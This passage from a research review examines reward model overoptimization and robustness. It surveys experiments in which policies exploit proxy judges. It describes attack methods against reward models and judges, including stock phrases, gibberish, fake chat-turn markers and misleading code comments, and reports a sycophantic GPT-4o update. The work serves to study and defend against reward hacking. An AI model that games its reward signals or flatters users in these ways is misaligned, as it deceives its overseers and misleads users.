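The interval excludes zero in five of the eight settings, all in favor of direct judges. The intervals don't account for variation between repeated training runs. The lead of direct judges grew with policy size when the judge was fixed at 4 billion parameters, but it showed no clear trend with judge size. Reasoning judges also improved less consistently with size than direct judges did. Training with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a slightly better policy than training with the 14-billion-parameter one.

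Overoptimization is clear in one run with a reasoning judge, where the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they are not on the same scale as the earlier ones. The drop in gold rating means the gold judge would pick a story from step 320 over one from step 460 about 85% of the time. Across the eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, and those trained with direct judges lost 60.

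Larger policies peaked sooner under reasoning judges. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller ones were near their peak when the runs ended at about step 460. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that policy size hardly affected where the gold reward peaked, but they compared policies at equal KL. A larger policy may move further in the same number of steps, which could explain the apparent conflict. Under direct judges, larger policies reached higher gold ratings.

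A judge's accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the policy it trained, even within a single run of the judge's own training. A reasoning judge saved after 250 steps, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the same judge saved after 300 steps, with 82.3% accuracy.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result on reasoning. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges showed the familiar rise and fall in reward from a gold-standard judge, while policies trained against reasoning judges received very high gold-standard rewards on both training and test prompts. The two kinds of judge that Raychev and colleagues compared differed in training as well as in reasoning, so the finding that larger judges help seems better supported than either claim about reasoning.

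### When the gold model shares the proxy's errors

Exploitation is visible in the gold reward only where the gold model and the proxy score answers differently. If both overrate the same bad answers, the gold reward will keep rising after a person would have noticed a decline. This is especially likely when the two models share pretraining data, an architecture or preference data. Shared errors could also exaggerate the benefit of a larger proxy, which may match the gold model more closely without being closer to human judgment.

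To measure the effect of a shared pretrained model, Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored its picks with other reward models of the same size. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model showed 89% to 94% of the apparent gain, while those from a pretraining run that differed only in its random seed showed 74% to 80%. A gold model that shares the proxy's pretrained model would therefore miss much of the overrating that even a slightly more independent one would reveal.

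Larger reward models compared summaries more accurately, but the overrated share of their apparent gain did not clearly shrink. Accuracy on held-out summary comparisons rose from 65.8% to 71.4% with size. Reward models from other pretraining runs confirmed 80% of the gain at 220 million parameters, 74% at 770 million and 76% at 3 billion. On the chat task, the confirmed share rose only from 78% to 81%.

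If reward models have different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. The team tested ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs, using best-of-64 on the summarization task. These are the shares of comparisons in which the larger T5 evaluator preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy:

| Parameters per reward model | Single reward model | Ensemble of five |
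|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% |

Ensembling helped at every size, and one 3-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models. Ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model helped less.

Under reinforcement learning, however, policies exploited errors that all five ensemble members shared. On the chat task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the team rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave the policy fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among ensemble members is useful in borderline cases, but that all members can extrapolate in the same wrong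 direction far from their training data. Their conclusion is less favorable to ensembles than that of an earlier study with synthetic labels.

The choice of evaluator also affected the results. The larger T5 evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the reward models it was checking. When the team used a PaLM 2 evaluator that had not been trained on those preferences, they found more cases in which further optimization made answers worse. The scores in the first table of this section come from the T5 evaluator, so they may understate the decline. Lambert describes a similar, earlier design at Anthropic, in which one 52-billion-parameter reward model guided training and another measured the result. The two models were trained on separate halves of the preference data but had the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues think this design may also have understated exploitation.

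Raychev and colleagues faced the same problem, because their gold judge, proxies and policies were all Qwen3 models. The gold judge also gave direct verdicts, which may have favored policies trained by direct judges. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained by a direct judge began with the same line. The gold judge still rated this policy above the one trained by a reasoning judge, though human readers who saw many of the stories might well have disagreed.

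The team therefore used a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to compare stories from two of the eight settings. It preferred stories from policies trained by direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). The gold ratings implied about 75%, though with wide uncertainty. The check is inconclusive about which kind of judge is better, but it suggests that some of the direct judges' lead was specific to the gold judge. The second judge belonged to the same model family, and the check involved no human raters. It also didn't test whether larger judges train better policies, so that result also depends on the original gold judge.

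Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk by taking the gold model and the proxies from different families. But they still trained the proxies on the gold model's labels, and a gold model can't be used to detect its own mistakes.

### A failure in a deployed model

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved real users and no gold model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward based on users' ratings was one of several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the updated model fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

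This is evidence that optimization could still exploit a leading developer's reward signals in 2025, but it is little help in judging the effect of reward model size, because OpenAI did not compare different sizes. OpenAI also calls its account of the causes an early assessment.

A larger reward model might not have prevented the failure. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would reward agreement. Increasing a reward model's size can reduce its errors in predicting labels, but not the difference between those labels and what the developer wants. Gold-model experiments exclude this kind of failure because they define the gold model's preferences as correct.

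## Fixed test sets of misleading answers

Training a policy against every reward model of interest takes a lot of compute, and the result depends on the gold model. It takes less compute to prepare pairs of answers in which the worse one looks good, then count how often a reward model scores the better one higher. This usually requires no gold model, because whoever prepared the pair knows where the flaw is. Every reward model scores the same pairs, so different sizes are easy to compare.

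### Fifteen million forum votes

The most encouraging results for scale come from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained reward models on votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and counted the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave about 15 million pairs, over 200 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had collected from labelers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, used each pair only once, and tracked the loss on twelve test sets during training.

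The team calls three of these test sets adversarial. The first comes from the chat part of the RM-Bench benchmark, whose developers inserted factual errors into answers. The second, OffsetBias, contains well-written answers that are off-topic or wrong. The third, mostly from the LLMBar benchmark, contains subtly flawed answers, such as a fluent reply to a slightly different request. Some of the bad answers are incomplete.

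On all three, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of training data, which means that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. Larger models also did better. The other test sets gave less uniform results:

| Kind of test | What makes an answer better | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | It lacks the planted or known flaw | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
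| Objective (6 sets) | It is correct, on code, math, knowledge or exact instructions | No improvement on any set | Falls slightly on some sets, rises on harder ones | Loss falls on all |
| Subjective (3 sets) | People or GPT-4 preferred it | No steady fall | No steady fall | No steady fall |

On the objective tests, more data can help a large reward model and harm a smaller one. On graduate-level science questions, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss rose during training. On a safety test, by contrast, loss fell for the smallest model, leveled off for the middle one and rose for the largest, apparently because the largest became too cautious about requests that only sound harmful.

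The variety of the preference data mattered less here than the variety of images did for CLIP. In a preliminary comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, 800,000 pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site worked about as well on general benchmarks as 800,000 from the whole network. Pairs from Reddit or Quora worked clearly worse. Perhaps the language model had already seen enough variety in pretraining and mainly had to learn from the votes what a good answer is.

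### How much of the gain is about style

Scores on the subjective tests may have failed to improve because the reward models came to give less weight to style than the raters did. Early in training, the models had about 82% accuracy on validation pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, and 57% where they preferred the shorter one. With more training, accuracy rose on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. Larger models' choices also tended to correlate less with answer length. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective tests, but more training data still didn't improve scores.

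The same adjustment helps explain what size contributed on the adversarial tests. The team fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets, both with and without the forum training first. That makes 18 comparisons on the adversarial sets, and the larger model was more accurate in every one. The results for the smallest dataset, with about 7,000 comparisons and no forum training, were:

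| Adversarial test | 7 billion | 72 billion | 7 billion, adjusted for style | 72 billion, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted factual errors | 51.9% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 81.0% |
| OffsetBias | 63.8% | 76.3% | 78.9% | 83.1% |
| Mostly LLMBar | 62.5% | 69.4% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

The larger model's average lead shrinks from 15 points to 3.5 after the adjustment. Its main advantage was apparently that length and formatting misled it less. The adjusted figures are too high for both models, though, because the adjustment uses the test's own labels to determine which style the bad answers tend to have.

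A weaker bias toward style is still useful, since a bias toward length is one of the errors that policies have exploited most often. The team also used the forum-trained models to pick the best of 256 answers, which is about 4.5 nats of optimization. The answers picked with the 72-billion-parameter model were shorter than those picked with the 7-billion-parameter model and scored much higher on ArenaHard. This agrees with the best-of-n results of Gao and colleagues, though it covers only light optimization.

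### Testing the claim that scale is not enough

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers for these pairs, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented court case or a missing part of a legal test. The flawed versions are on average only 1% longer, so length is little help in identifying them. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar.

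Eight publicly available reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem. As evidence, they say that the largest model, InternLM2, did worse than two much smaller Skywork models on most kinds of flaw. But in their results, InternLM2 did better than each Skywork model on six of the thirteen kinds, worse on five and the same on two.

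These comparisons also mix model families, which differ in training data as well as size. InternLM2 is the only family with the same line of reward models at two sizes:

| Flaw in the worse answer | Test pairs | InternLM2, 1.8 billion | InternLM2, 20 billion | Skywork, 3 billion | Skywork, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or padded authority | 198 | 90% | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Broken legal reasoning | 140 | 66% | 81% | 89% | 84% |
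| Flattery, or wrong use of caveats | 210 | 63% | 83% | 82% | 86% |
| Answer to a different request | 226 | 52% | 67% | 81% | 92% |
| Polished but wrong | 193 | 79% | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| All pairs | 967 | 70.0% | 79.9% | 82.8% | 84.1% |

The large InternLM2 model, eleven times the size of the small one, made about a third fewer errors. Accuracy rose on ten of the thirteen kinds of flaw, stayed the same on one, and fell on two, both of which involve false authority. On answers padded with irrelevant citations, the small model was right on 64 of 67 pairs and the large one on 53. On answers padded with legal jargon, the large model got four fewer pairs right, which could be chance.

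The large InternLM2 model falls behind the Skywork models overall because it does poorly on pairs where the misleading answer addresses a different request. Without those pairs, it would score 84%, slightly ahead of their 83% and 82%. So size helps on RewardHackBench, but training differences matter about as much. Of the eight models, the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 71.0%, 71.8% and 84.1%, a wider spread than the gap between the two InternLM2 sizes.

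Size helped less when a plain correct answer was paired with an elaborately presented wrong one, as in the hard version of RM-Bench. On that version's chat questions, the small InternLM2 model chose correctly 24% of the time and the large one 29%, both far below the 50% expected from guessing. WorldPM's test of inserted factual errors used RM-Bench's original answers, not these restyled ones, so it was an easier test of the same skill.

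Targeted correction was much more effective. In its last step, a reward model scores an answer by taking the dot product of a fixed vector w and h, its internal representation of the answer. For each model's weakest categories, Liu and colleagues took training pairs that the model had ranked incorrectly, calculated the average change in h from the good answer to the flawed one, and removed that direction from w. This raised accuracy in those categories by an average of 21.1 points, using fewer than 160 training pairs and no further training. On RM-Bench's hard chat questions, it raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 17% to 54%. But developers can make such a correction only after finding examples of the flaw.

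### Rewording that keeps the meaning

A reward model can also go wrong when nobody has added a flaw. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed pairs from RewardBench, a standard reward model benchmark, in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. The changes included paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, and appending meaningless phrases. They tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

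RewardBench's math pairs are flawed because every correct answer gives its result in a box and every wrong one gives it under a heading. When the team swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter reward model fell from 95% to 73%, so much of its apparent skill at judging math had come from the formatting.

Wu and colleagues report that scores dropped by similar amounts for smaller and larger models. Their best evidence on size comes from two Skywork-Critic models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from the same base model family. Swapping the math formats lowered both models' scores by 15 points. Typing errors lowered them by 2 to 5 points, slightly less for the larger model. In a harsher test, the team added code comments describing the correct program as bad and the incorrect one as good. Accuracy fell from 97% to 21% for the smaller model and from 99% to 42% for the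 larger. But when they appended the other program after the point where each program stops running, the larger model did worse, with 49% accuracy against the smaller model's 62%.

As with RewardHackBench, a direct remedy helped more reliably than size. The team trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat pairs, this training cut the average drop from 15.3 to 7.9 points, and it also helped with changes unlike paraphrasing. However, it lowered accuracy on the unaltered pairs from 93.6% to 90.5%. When the team used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, a language model judge preferred its picks to those of a normally trained one in up to 59% of comparisons. In this case, robustness on a fixed test carried over to light optimization.

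### Strings that fool language model judges

The clearest case of larger models doing worse involves judges that check an answer against a reference solution. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave such judges ten strings that contain no answer, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a solution, all of which a judge should reject. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters accepted the strings 12.6% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version accepted them 66.8% of the time. For LLaMA 3, the figures were 76.9% at 8 billion parameters and 80.6% at 70 billion.

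Acceptance did not rise consistently with model size. Among seven Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest strings, but it was nearly useless as a judge, agreeing with GPT-4o little more than chance would predict. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models tend to solve the question themselves and check the reference against their own solution, paying too little attention to the answer they are supposed to judge. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. They also tried letting the judge reason in writing and taking a majority vote over five attempts:

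| How the judge worked | Strings accepted, 7 billion | Strings accepted, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 12.6% | 66.8% |
| Written reasoning and majority vote | 40.4% | 50.9% |
| Question removed | 1.9% | 11.6% |

Removing the question helped a lot, which supports their explanation. But on one set of general reasoning questions, the 72-billion-parameter judge still accepted 50% of the strings when the question was removed. Reasoning made the smaller judge much worse and the larger one somewhat better, so the gap between sizes depends heavily on the prompt.

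Training removed most of the weakness. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 ordinary judging examples reduced acceptance to an average of 1.1%, although one string was still accepted 11.5% of the time on one set of questions. Adding 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences, labeled as wrong, reduced the average to 0.1% and the worst case to 2.9%. The 72-billion-parameter model that accepted so many of the strings had labeled the ordinary examples, so it evidently judged real attempts well enough to train a judge more robust than itself.

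The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 72-billion-parameter judge. The team discovered the problem while training a policy against that judge, when the policy stopped answering questions and wrote little except stock opening phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct. The test set includes phrases from that run, so this judge's results partly reflect an attack that had already succeeded against it. But the judge also accepted bare punctuation far more often than the 7-billion-parameter one did, and the LLaMA models, which were not involved in the discovery, accepted even more of the test strings.

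### Why a hard test is not an attack

Most of these test sets are adversarial in that they were designed to mislead. In the attacks on classifiers described earlier, the attacker also observed a particular model's responses and adjusted the input until the model failed. People who write a fixed test do not know the weaknesses of reward models that have not been trained yet. Wu and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark and expect that changes learned against a specific model would do more damage.

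In the toy model of Miller and colleagues, accuracy under shift is linearly related to accuracy on the original distribution if the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. A fixed test set nearly meets this condition because its items don't change when the reward model does. The items can still be much harder than naturally shifted data, since they may exploit a weakness that many reward models share, such as scoring longer answers higher.

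Searching over many answers can expose errors even in a very accurate reward model. Suppose a model overrates 2% of flawed answers and its errors are independent. A test with one flawed answer per prompt will put its accuracy at 98%, but an optimizer that tries 100 flawed answers to the same prompt will find at least one that the model overrates with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If a larger reward model overrates only 0.2%, the same search succeeds 18% of the time, but a search of 1,000 answers succeeds 86% of the time. The larger model is an improvement because an attacker must try ten times as many answers for about the same chance of success. However, the test scores of 98% and 99.8% give little idea of how either model would perform against a large search.

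Real errors are not independent, and a search can use failed attempts to guide later ones, so the true effect could be weaker or stronger. For example, the reading system Jia and Liang tested lost far more accuracy when a long search chose the distracting sentence than when the sentence was chosen at random.

A fixed test also ignores how likely a policy is to write the misleading answer. If a policy writes some empty phrase in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 10% of the time, only 0.4% of the answers earn a reward this way, but reinforcement learning can still make the phrase more frequent. If the policy never writes the phrase, the judge's weakness does no harm. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) addresses this by measuring how often judges accept fixed strings and then training a policy against those judges under the same configuration.

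WorldPM's power law is therefore good evidence about the trend for distribution shift. It shows that reward models get better at recognizing known kinds of misleading answer as data and size increase, much as image classifiers improved on unfamiliar photographs. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the vulnerabilities behind reward hacking may come from too little training data. Their adversarial tests can't establish this, because the tests don't search for the errors that remain. The researchers did use reinforcement learning to train policies against two reward models, and the one with forum training gave better results, by 1 to 8 points on their internal tests. But both reward models had 72 billion parameters, so the experiment didn't test the effect of size.

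The judge-fooling strings are the exception that fits this reading. They include phrases that a policy found by optimizing against a judge, and the benefit of size is most erratic on them. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, which was built from one network's mistakes, also departed from the usual line, but in the other direction. Later image classifiers improved on it unusually fast, while larger judges often did worse on the strings. How a test's items were found may matter more than whether the test is called adversarial.

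## Deliberate search for bad answers that reward models score highly

The most direct test of adversarial robustness is to search for bad answers that a particular reward model scores highly, using each score to guide the next attempt. Most reward models tested this way have done badly, including one with 340 billion parameters. It is less clear how often a policy would find these errors in ordinary training.

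### Editing a rejected answer until it wins

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin attacked a reward model they had built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 100 prompts from the benchmark RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three worse ones, and kept only prompts on which every reward model in the comparison ranked the good answer first. The search edited a worse answer and succeeded if the edited version outscored the good one.

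The team tried three kinds of edit. Crude edits introduced spelling errors and repeated, deleted or swapped words. Gradient-guided swaps replaced words using the reward model's gradients, which requires access to its parameters. Context-guided swaps used a separate language model to propose words that fit the surrounding text. Each step of the search built on the last, scoring 256 edited versions and keeping the best 16. In up to 512 steps, the search could score about 131,000 versions of one answer, roughly twice as many as Gao and colleagues scored in their largest best-of-n runs.

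Crude edits succeeded on 93.3% of the answers, gradient-guided swaps on 95.3% and context-guided swaps on 99.3%. Context-guided swaps also needed the fewest steps, an average of 49 compared with 94 for gradient-guided swaps, so an attacker who can see only the scores is at no disadvantage.

These figures probably overstate the problem a little, because nobody checked that the edited answers were still worse. In one published example, context-guided swaps turned part of an unsafe answer into warnings against misuse, so the edited answer deserved a higher score. Crude edits and gradient-guided swaps mostly left garbled text, so this objection hardly applies to them.

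A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted any rise in score as a success. It succeeded 2.3% of the time, but this rate can't be compared with the others because the criterion is different.

### Three sizes of one reward model

Tamber and colleagues ran the same attacks on Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, apparently without any adversarial training. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in parentheses (a failed search counts as 512):

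| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Context-guided swaps | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Inserted sentences | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the hardest to attack with edits, and the largest model was about as easy to attack as the smallest. Inserted sentences rarely worked, but they worked most often on the largest model. Size also had irregular effects on some of the classifiers that Howe and colleagues attacked. In contrast, WorldPM's loss on fixed adversarial tests fell steadily as model size increased.

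The table can't establish a trend because it covers only one family and three sizes. The models also differ in more than size, since the two smaller ones started from Llama 3.2 and the largest from Llama 3.1. Of the two Llama 3.2 models, the larger was clearly more robust to edits. The number of edits needed also depends on how far apart the two answers' scores were at the start, so a reward model with a wider starting gap can look more robust even if each edit moves its scores just as much.

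The results are more encouraging about adding training data than about increasing model size. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model and the team's own undefended reward model started from the same Llama model, but the Skywork model was trained on 26 million pairs and the team's on far fewer, including 80,000 from an earlier Skywork release. Crude edits succeeded on 57% of answers against the Skywork model and 93% against the team's. The two models also differ in data quality and training recipe, so the quantity of data may not be the whole explanation. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was also much less robust than the 3-billion-parameter one, despite being trained on the same pairs.

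Tiwari and colleagues found that the larger of two process reward models was harder to exploit. They used gradients to search for short sequences of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed math solutions. Against the model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 out of 1, and the same tokens worked on problems that the search had not used. Against the 7-billion-parameter version, the best result was a rise from 0.29 to 0.35. But the search may have been too weak to find the larger model's flaws, and two sizes provide little evidence of a trend.

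### Training a policy to attack

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked much larger reward models with a method called Adv-RM. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. Let R₁ be the target's score, R₂ the second model's score, and T(x) the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the prompt x. The attacking policy's reward was

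R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

The constant C ensures that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The team set λ between 8 and 12, so once an answer had passed the threshold, the policy gained far more from lowering the second model's score than from raising the target's score further.

An attack succeeded if the target preferred the policy's answer to an ordinary one and a judge had the opposite preference. The team used human judges as well as two large language models. For comparison, they also trained a policy in the ordinary way against each target, for three times as long as gave the best results:

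| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Ordinary overoptimization, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

A policy with 8 billion parameters could reliably find bad answers that a reward model more than forty times its size scored highly. The success rate with human judges falls as the target reward models get larger, but this is weak evidence that size makes them harder to exploit, because the targets come from different families, the second reward model was not the same for all three, and the human judges saw only about 50 pairs per method.

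The weaknesses differed from model to model. The 27-billion-parameter model rewarded answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one gave high scores to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion one scored answers without punctuation too highly. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. Larger reward models evidently have some errors that smaller ones do not.

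In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) extended the search beyond natural language by scrambling a policy's output into gibberish before the reward model scored it. Their main target was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. After training, the gibberish averaged 43.8 in the more successful of two versions, and all 800 samples outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 26-point lead means people would be virtually certain to prefer the gibberish.

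Random gibberish averaged −3.4, so the reward model gives most nonsense a low score. The errors appear only when something searches for them, and unfamiliar text alone isn't enough to produce a high score. In this respect the reward model behaves much more like an image classifier under attack than one under natural shift.

### Retraining on what the searches find

Tamber and colleagues also tested several forms of adversarial training. For edits and inserted sentences, they added a penalty to the usual loss on preference pairs:

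loss = preference loss + w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

Here y is an answer from the training data, y′ is the same answer after one edit or insertion, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless the change raises the score. Another method shifted the words' numerical representations slightly in the direction that most increased the loss, much as attacks on images shift pixels. Combined training used all of these methods.

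The table shows success rates against the team's 3-billion-parameter reward model. The last column is for a model trained only on gradient-guided swaps, with a much stronger penalty:

| Attack | No adversarial training | Combined training, medium strength | Gradient-guided swaps only, high strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 42.0% |
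| Context-guided swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% | 1.04% |

Neither defense did much to stop context-guided swaps, though both made them slower. Average accuracy on ordinary preference tests fell by at most half a percentage point, from 63.3% to 62.8%. Training on inserted sentences also made edits somewhat harder, but training on edits gave little protection against inserted sentences.

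How well a defense appears to work depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, so testing it against a small search can mislead developers. The team showed this by making crude edits to passages to fool a related kind of model, which scores passages for their relevance to a search query. When the search could score about 8,000 versions of a passage, adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9%. When the search could score sixteen times as many, adversarial training cut the rate only from 99.7% to 78%.

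Bukharin and colleagues retrained reward models on about 1,000 of the answers their attacking policy found, each paired with a better ordinary answer. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked. Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The whole procedure used three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

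They retrained only 8-billion-parameter reward models, so nobody knows whether two rounds of retraining would have been enough for the 340-billion-parameter one. The retrained models withstood only the attack they were trained on. The method also can't find answers that both of its reward models overrate, and such answers are common when the two models share training data.

Developers can also try to detect exploitation without changing the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one policy to exploit a frozen reward model and a detector to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. The detector then reduced the reward for suspicious answers during RLHF. A detector trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others. Exploitation also spread across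 domains, as a policy trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without being rewarded for sycophancy.

### Would ordinary training find these answers?

Many of the answers these searches find are garbled, and a policy that starts out writing fluent text would almost never produce them. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, measured the perplexity of strings that fool yes-or-no judges. A perplexity of 10 means each token had, on average, about a one-in-ten chance of coming next. They report that strings found with gradients have a perplexity between a million and a hundred million. A five-token string with a perplexity of a million has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so no training run would ever sample it, whereas a long run could well sample one with a perplexity of 10, which has a probability of 10⁻⁵.

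Reinforcement learning can also reach an improbable answer gradually if the steps on the way earn more reward. Adv-RM shows this is possible, since its attacking policy began as an ordinary chat model. But Adv-RM rewarded that policy directly for bad answers. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter proxy reward model and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Bukharin and colleagues counted answers that scored above average on the proxy but near the bottom on the gold model. The attacking policy produced such answers for 93% of training prompts, compared with 3% for ordinary overoptimization. Most answers from the overoptimized policy were still good, with minor faults such as too much formatting.

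The scrambled gibberish is even harder to reach. Zhang and colleagues had to scramble the policy's output to produce it, and they used no KL penalty. An ordinary policy would first have to stop producing fluent text, and because random gibberish scores very low, early steps in that direction would lose reward.

These results suggest that failure under search overstates the danger in ordinary training, but a policy may find exploits that a search has missed. Li and colleagues looked for more likely strings by sampling from the judge's next-token predictions. When these strings replaced the whole answer, at least one in the set fooled the judge on over 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems, using a 30-billion-parameter judge to supply the reward, and gave the policy none of the strings.

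In 5 of 10 runs on one dataset and 3 of 10 on another, the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Of the wrong answers it approved, 88% were empty. The policy also rediscovered one family of strings from the search, those that imitate the markers separating turns in a chat. After the team fine-tuned the judge on the strings they had found, none of the 20 runs reached 200 approved wrong answers, and the judge almost stopped approving empty ones.

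So a search can help to fix an exploit that it did not itself find. As a forecast of which models a policy will exploit, it has a poor record:

| Model supplying the reward | Result of the search | Result of ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, a general model used as a judge | Fooled on 100% of questions | Exploited in 8 of 20 runs |
| Omni-Judge, a specialized judge | Fooled on 49% to 99.8%, depending on the dataset | Not exploited |
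| General-Verifier, a specialized judge | Fooled on less than 4% | Exploited in 5 of 5 runs |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | Scores fell instead of rising | Reward of 1.0 with accuracy at zero |

Omni-Judge's weakness did no harm because the small policy never found it. General-Verifier resisted the strings, but when a policy submitted unfinished solutions, it made up the missing answer and approved them. The last row shows the one-sentence exploit from Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. In these last two cases, the policy was rewarded for leaving things out, while the searches had looked for text to add.

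The comparison puts the searches at a slight disadvantage, because Li and colleagues tested the two specialized judges with strings found on other models. A different set of strings fooled General-Verifier on 32% of questions in one dataset. Also, three of the four models are yes-or-no judges, which a policy may exploit differently from a reward model that gives a score. Still, how much an exploit matters in training seems to depend on how close it is to what the policy already does. The stock opening phrases that fooled the judge in Zhao and colleagues' training run are an extreme case, since policies write them all the time.

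Policy size may also matter. When Li and colleagues replaced the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter one, the judge approved between 96 and 191 wrong answers in each of three runs, so no run reached 200. The larger policy solved more of the problems and had less reward to gain from exploiting the judge.

### Policies trained against hardened reward models

Tamber and colleagues tested whether adversarial training deals only with garbled answers, in which case it should make little difference to a policy that never writes them. They trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters against reward models of the same size, with and without combined adversarial training. Under the same KL penalty, policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point. The team had rescaled each reward model's scores to have the same spread on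 the starting policy's answers, so the difference wasn't simply due to adversarial training shrinking the scores.

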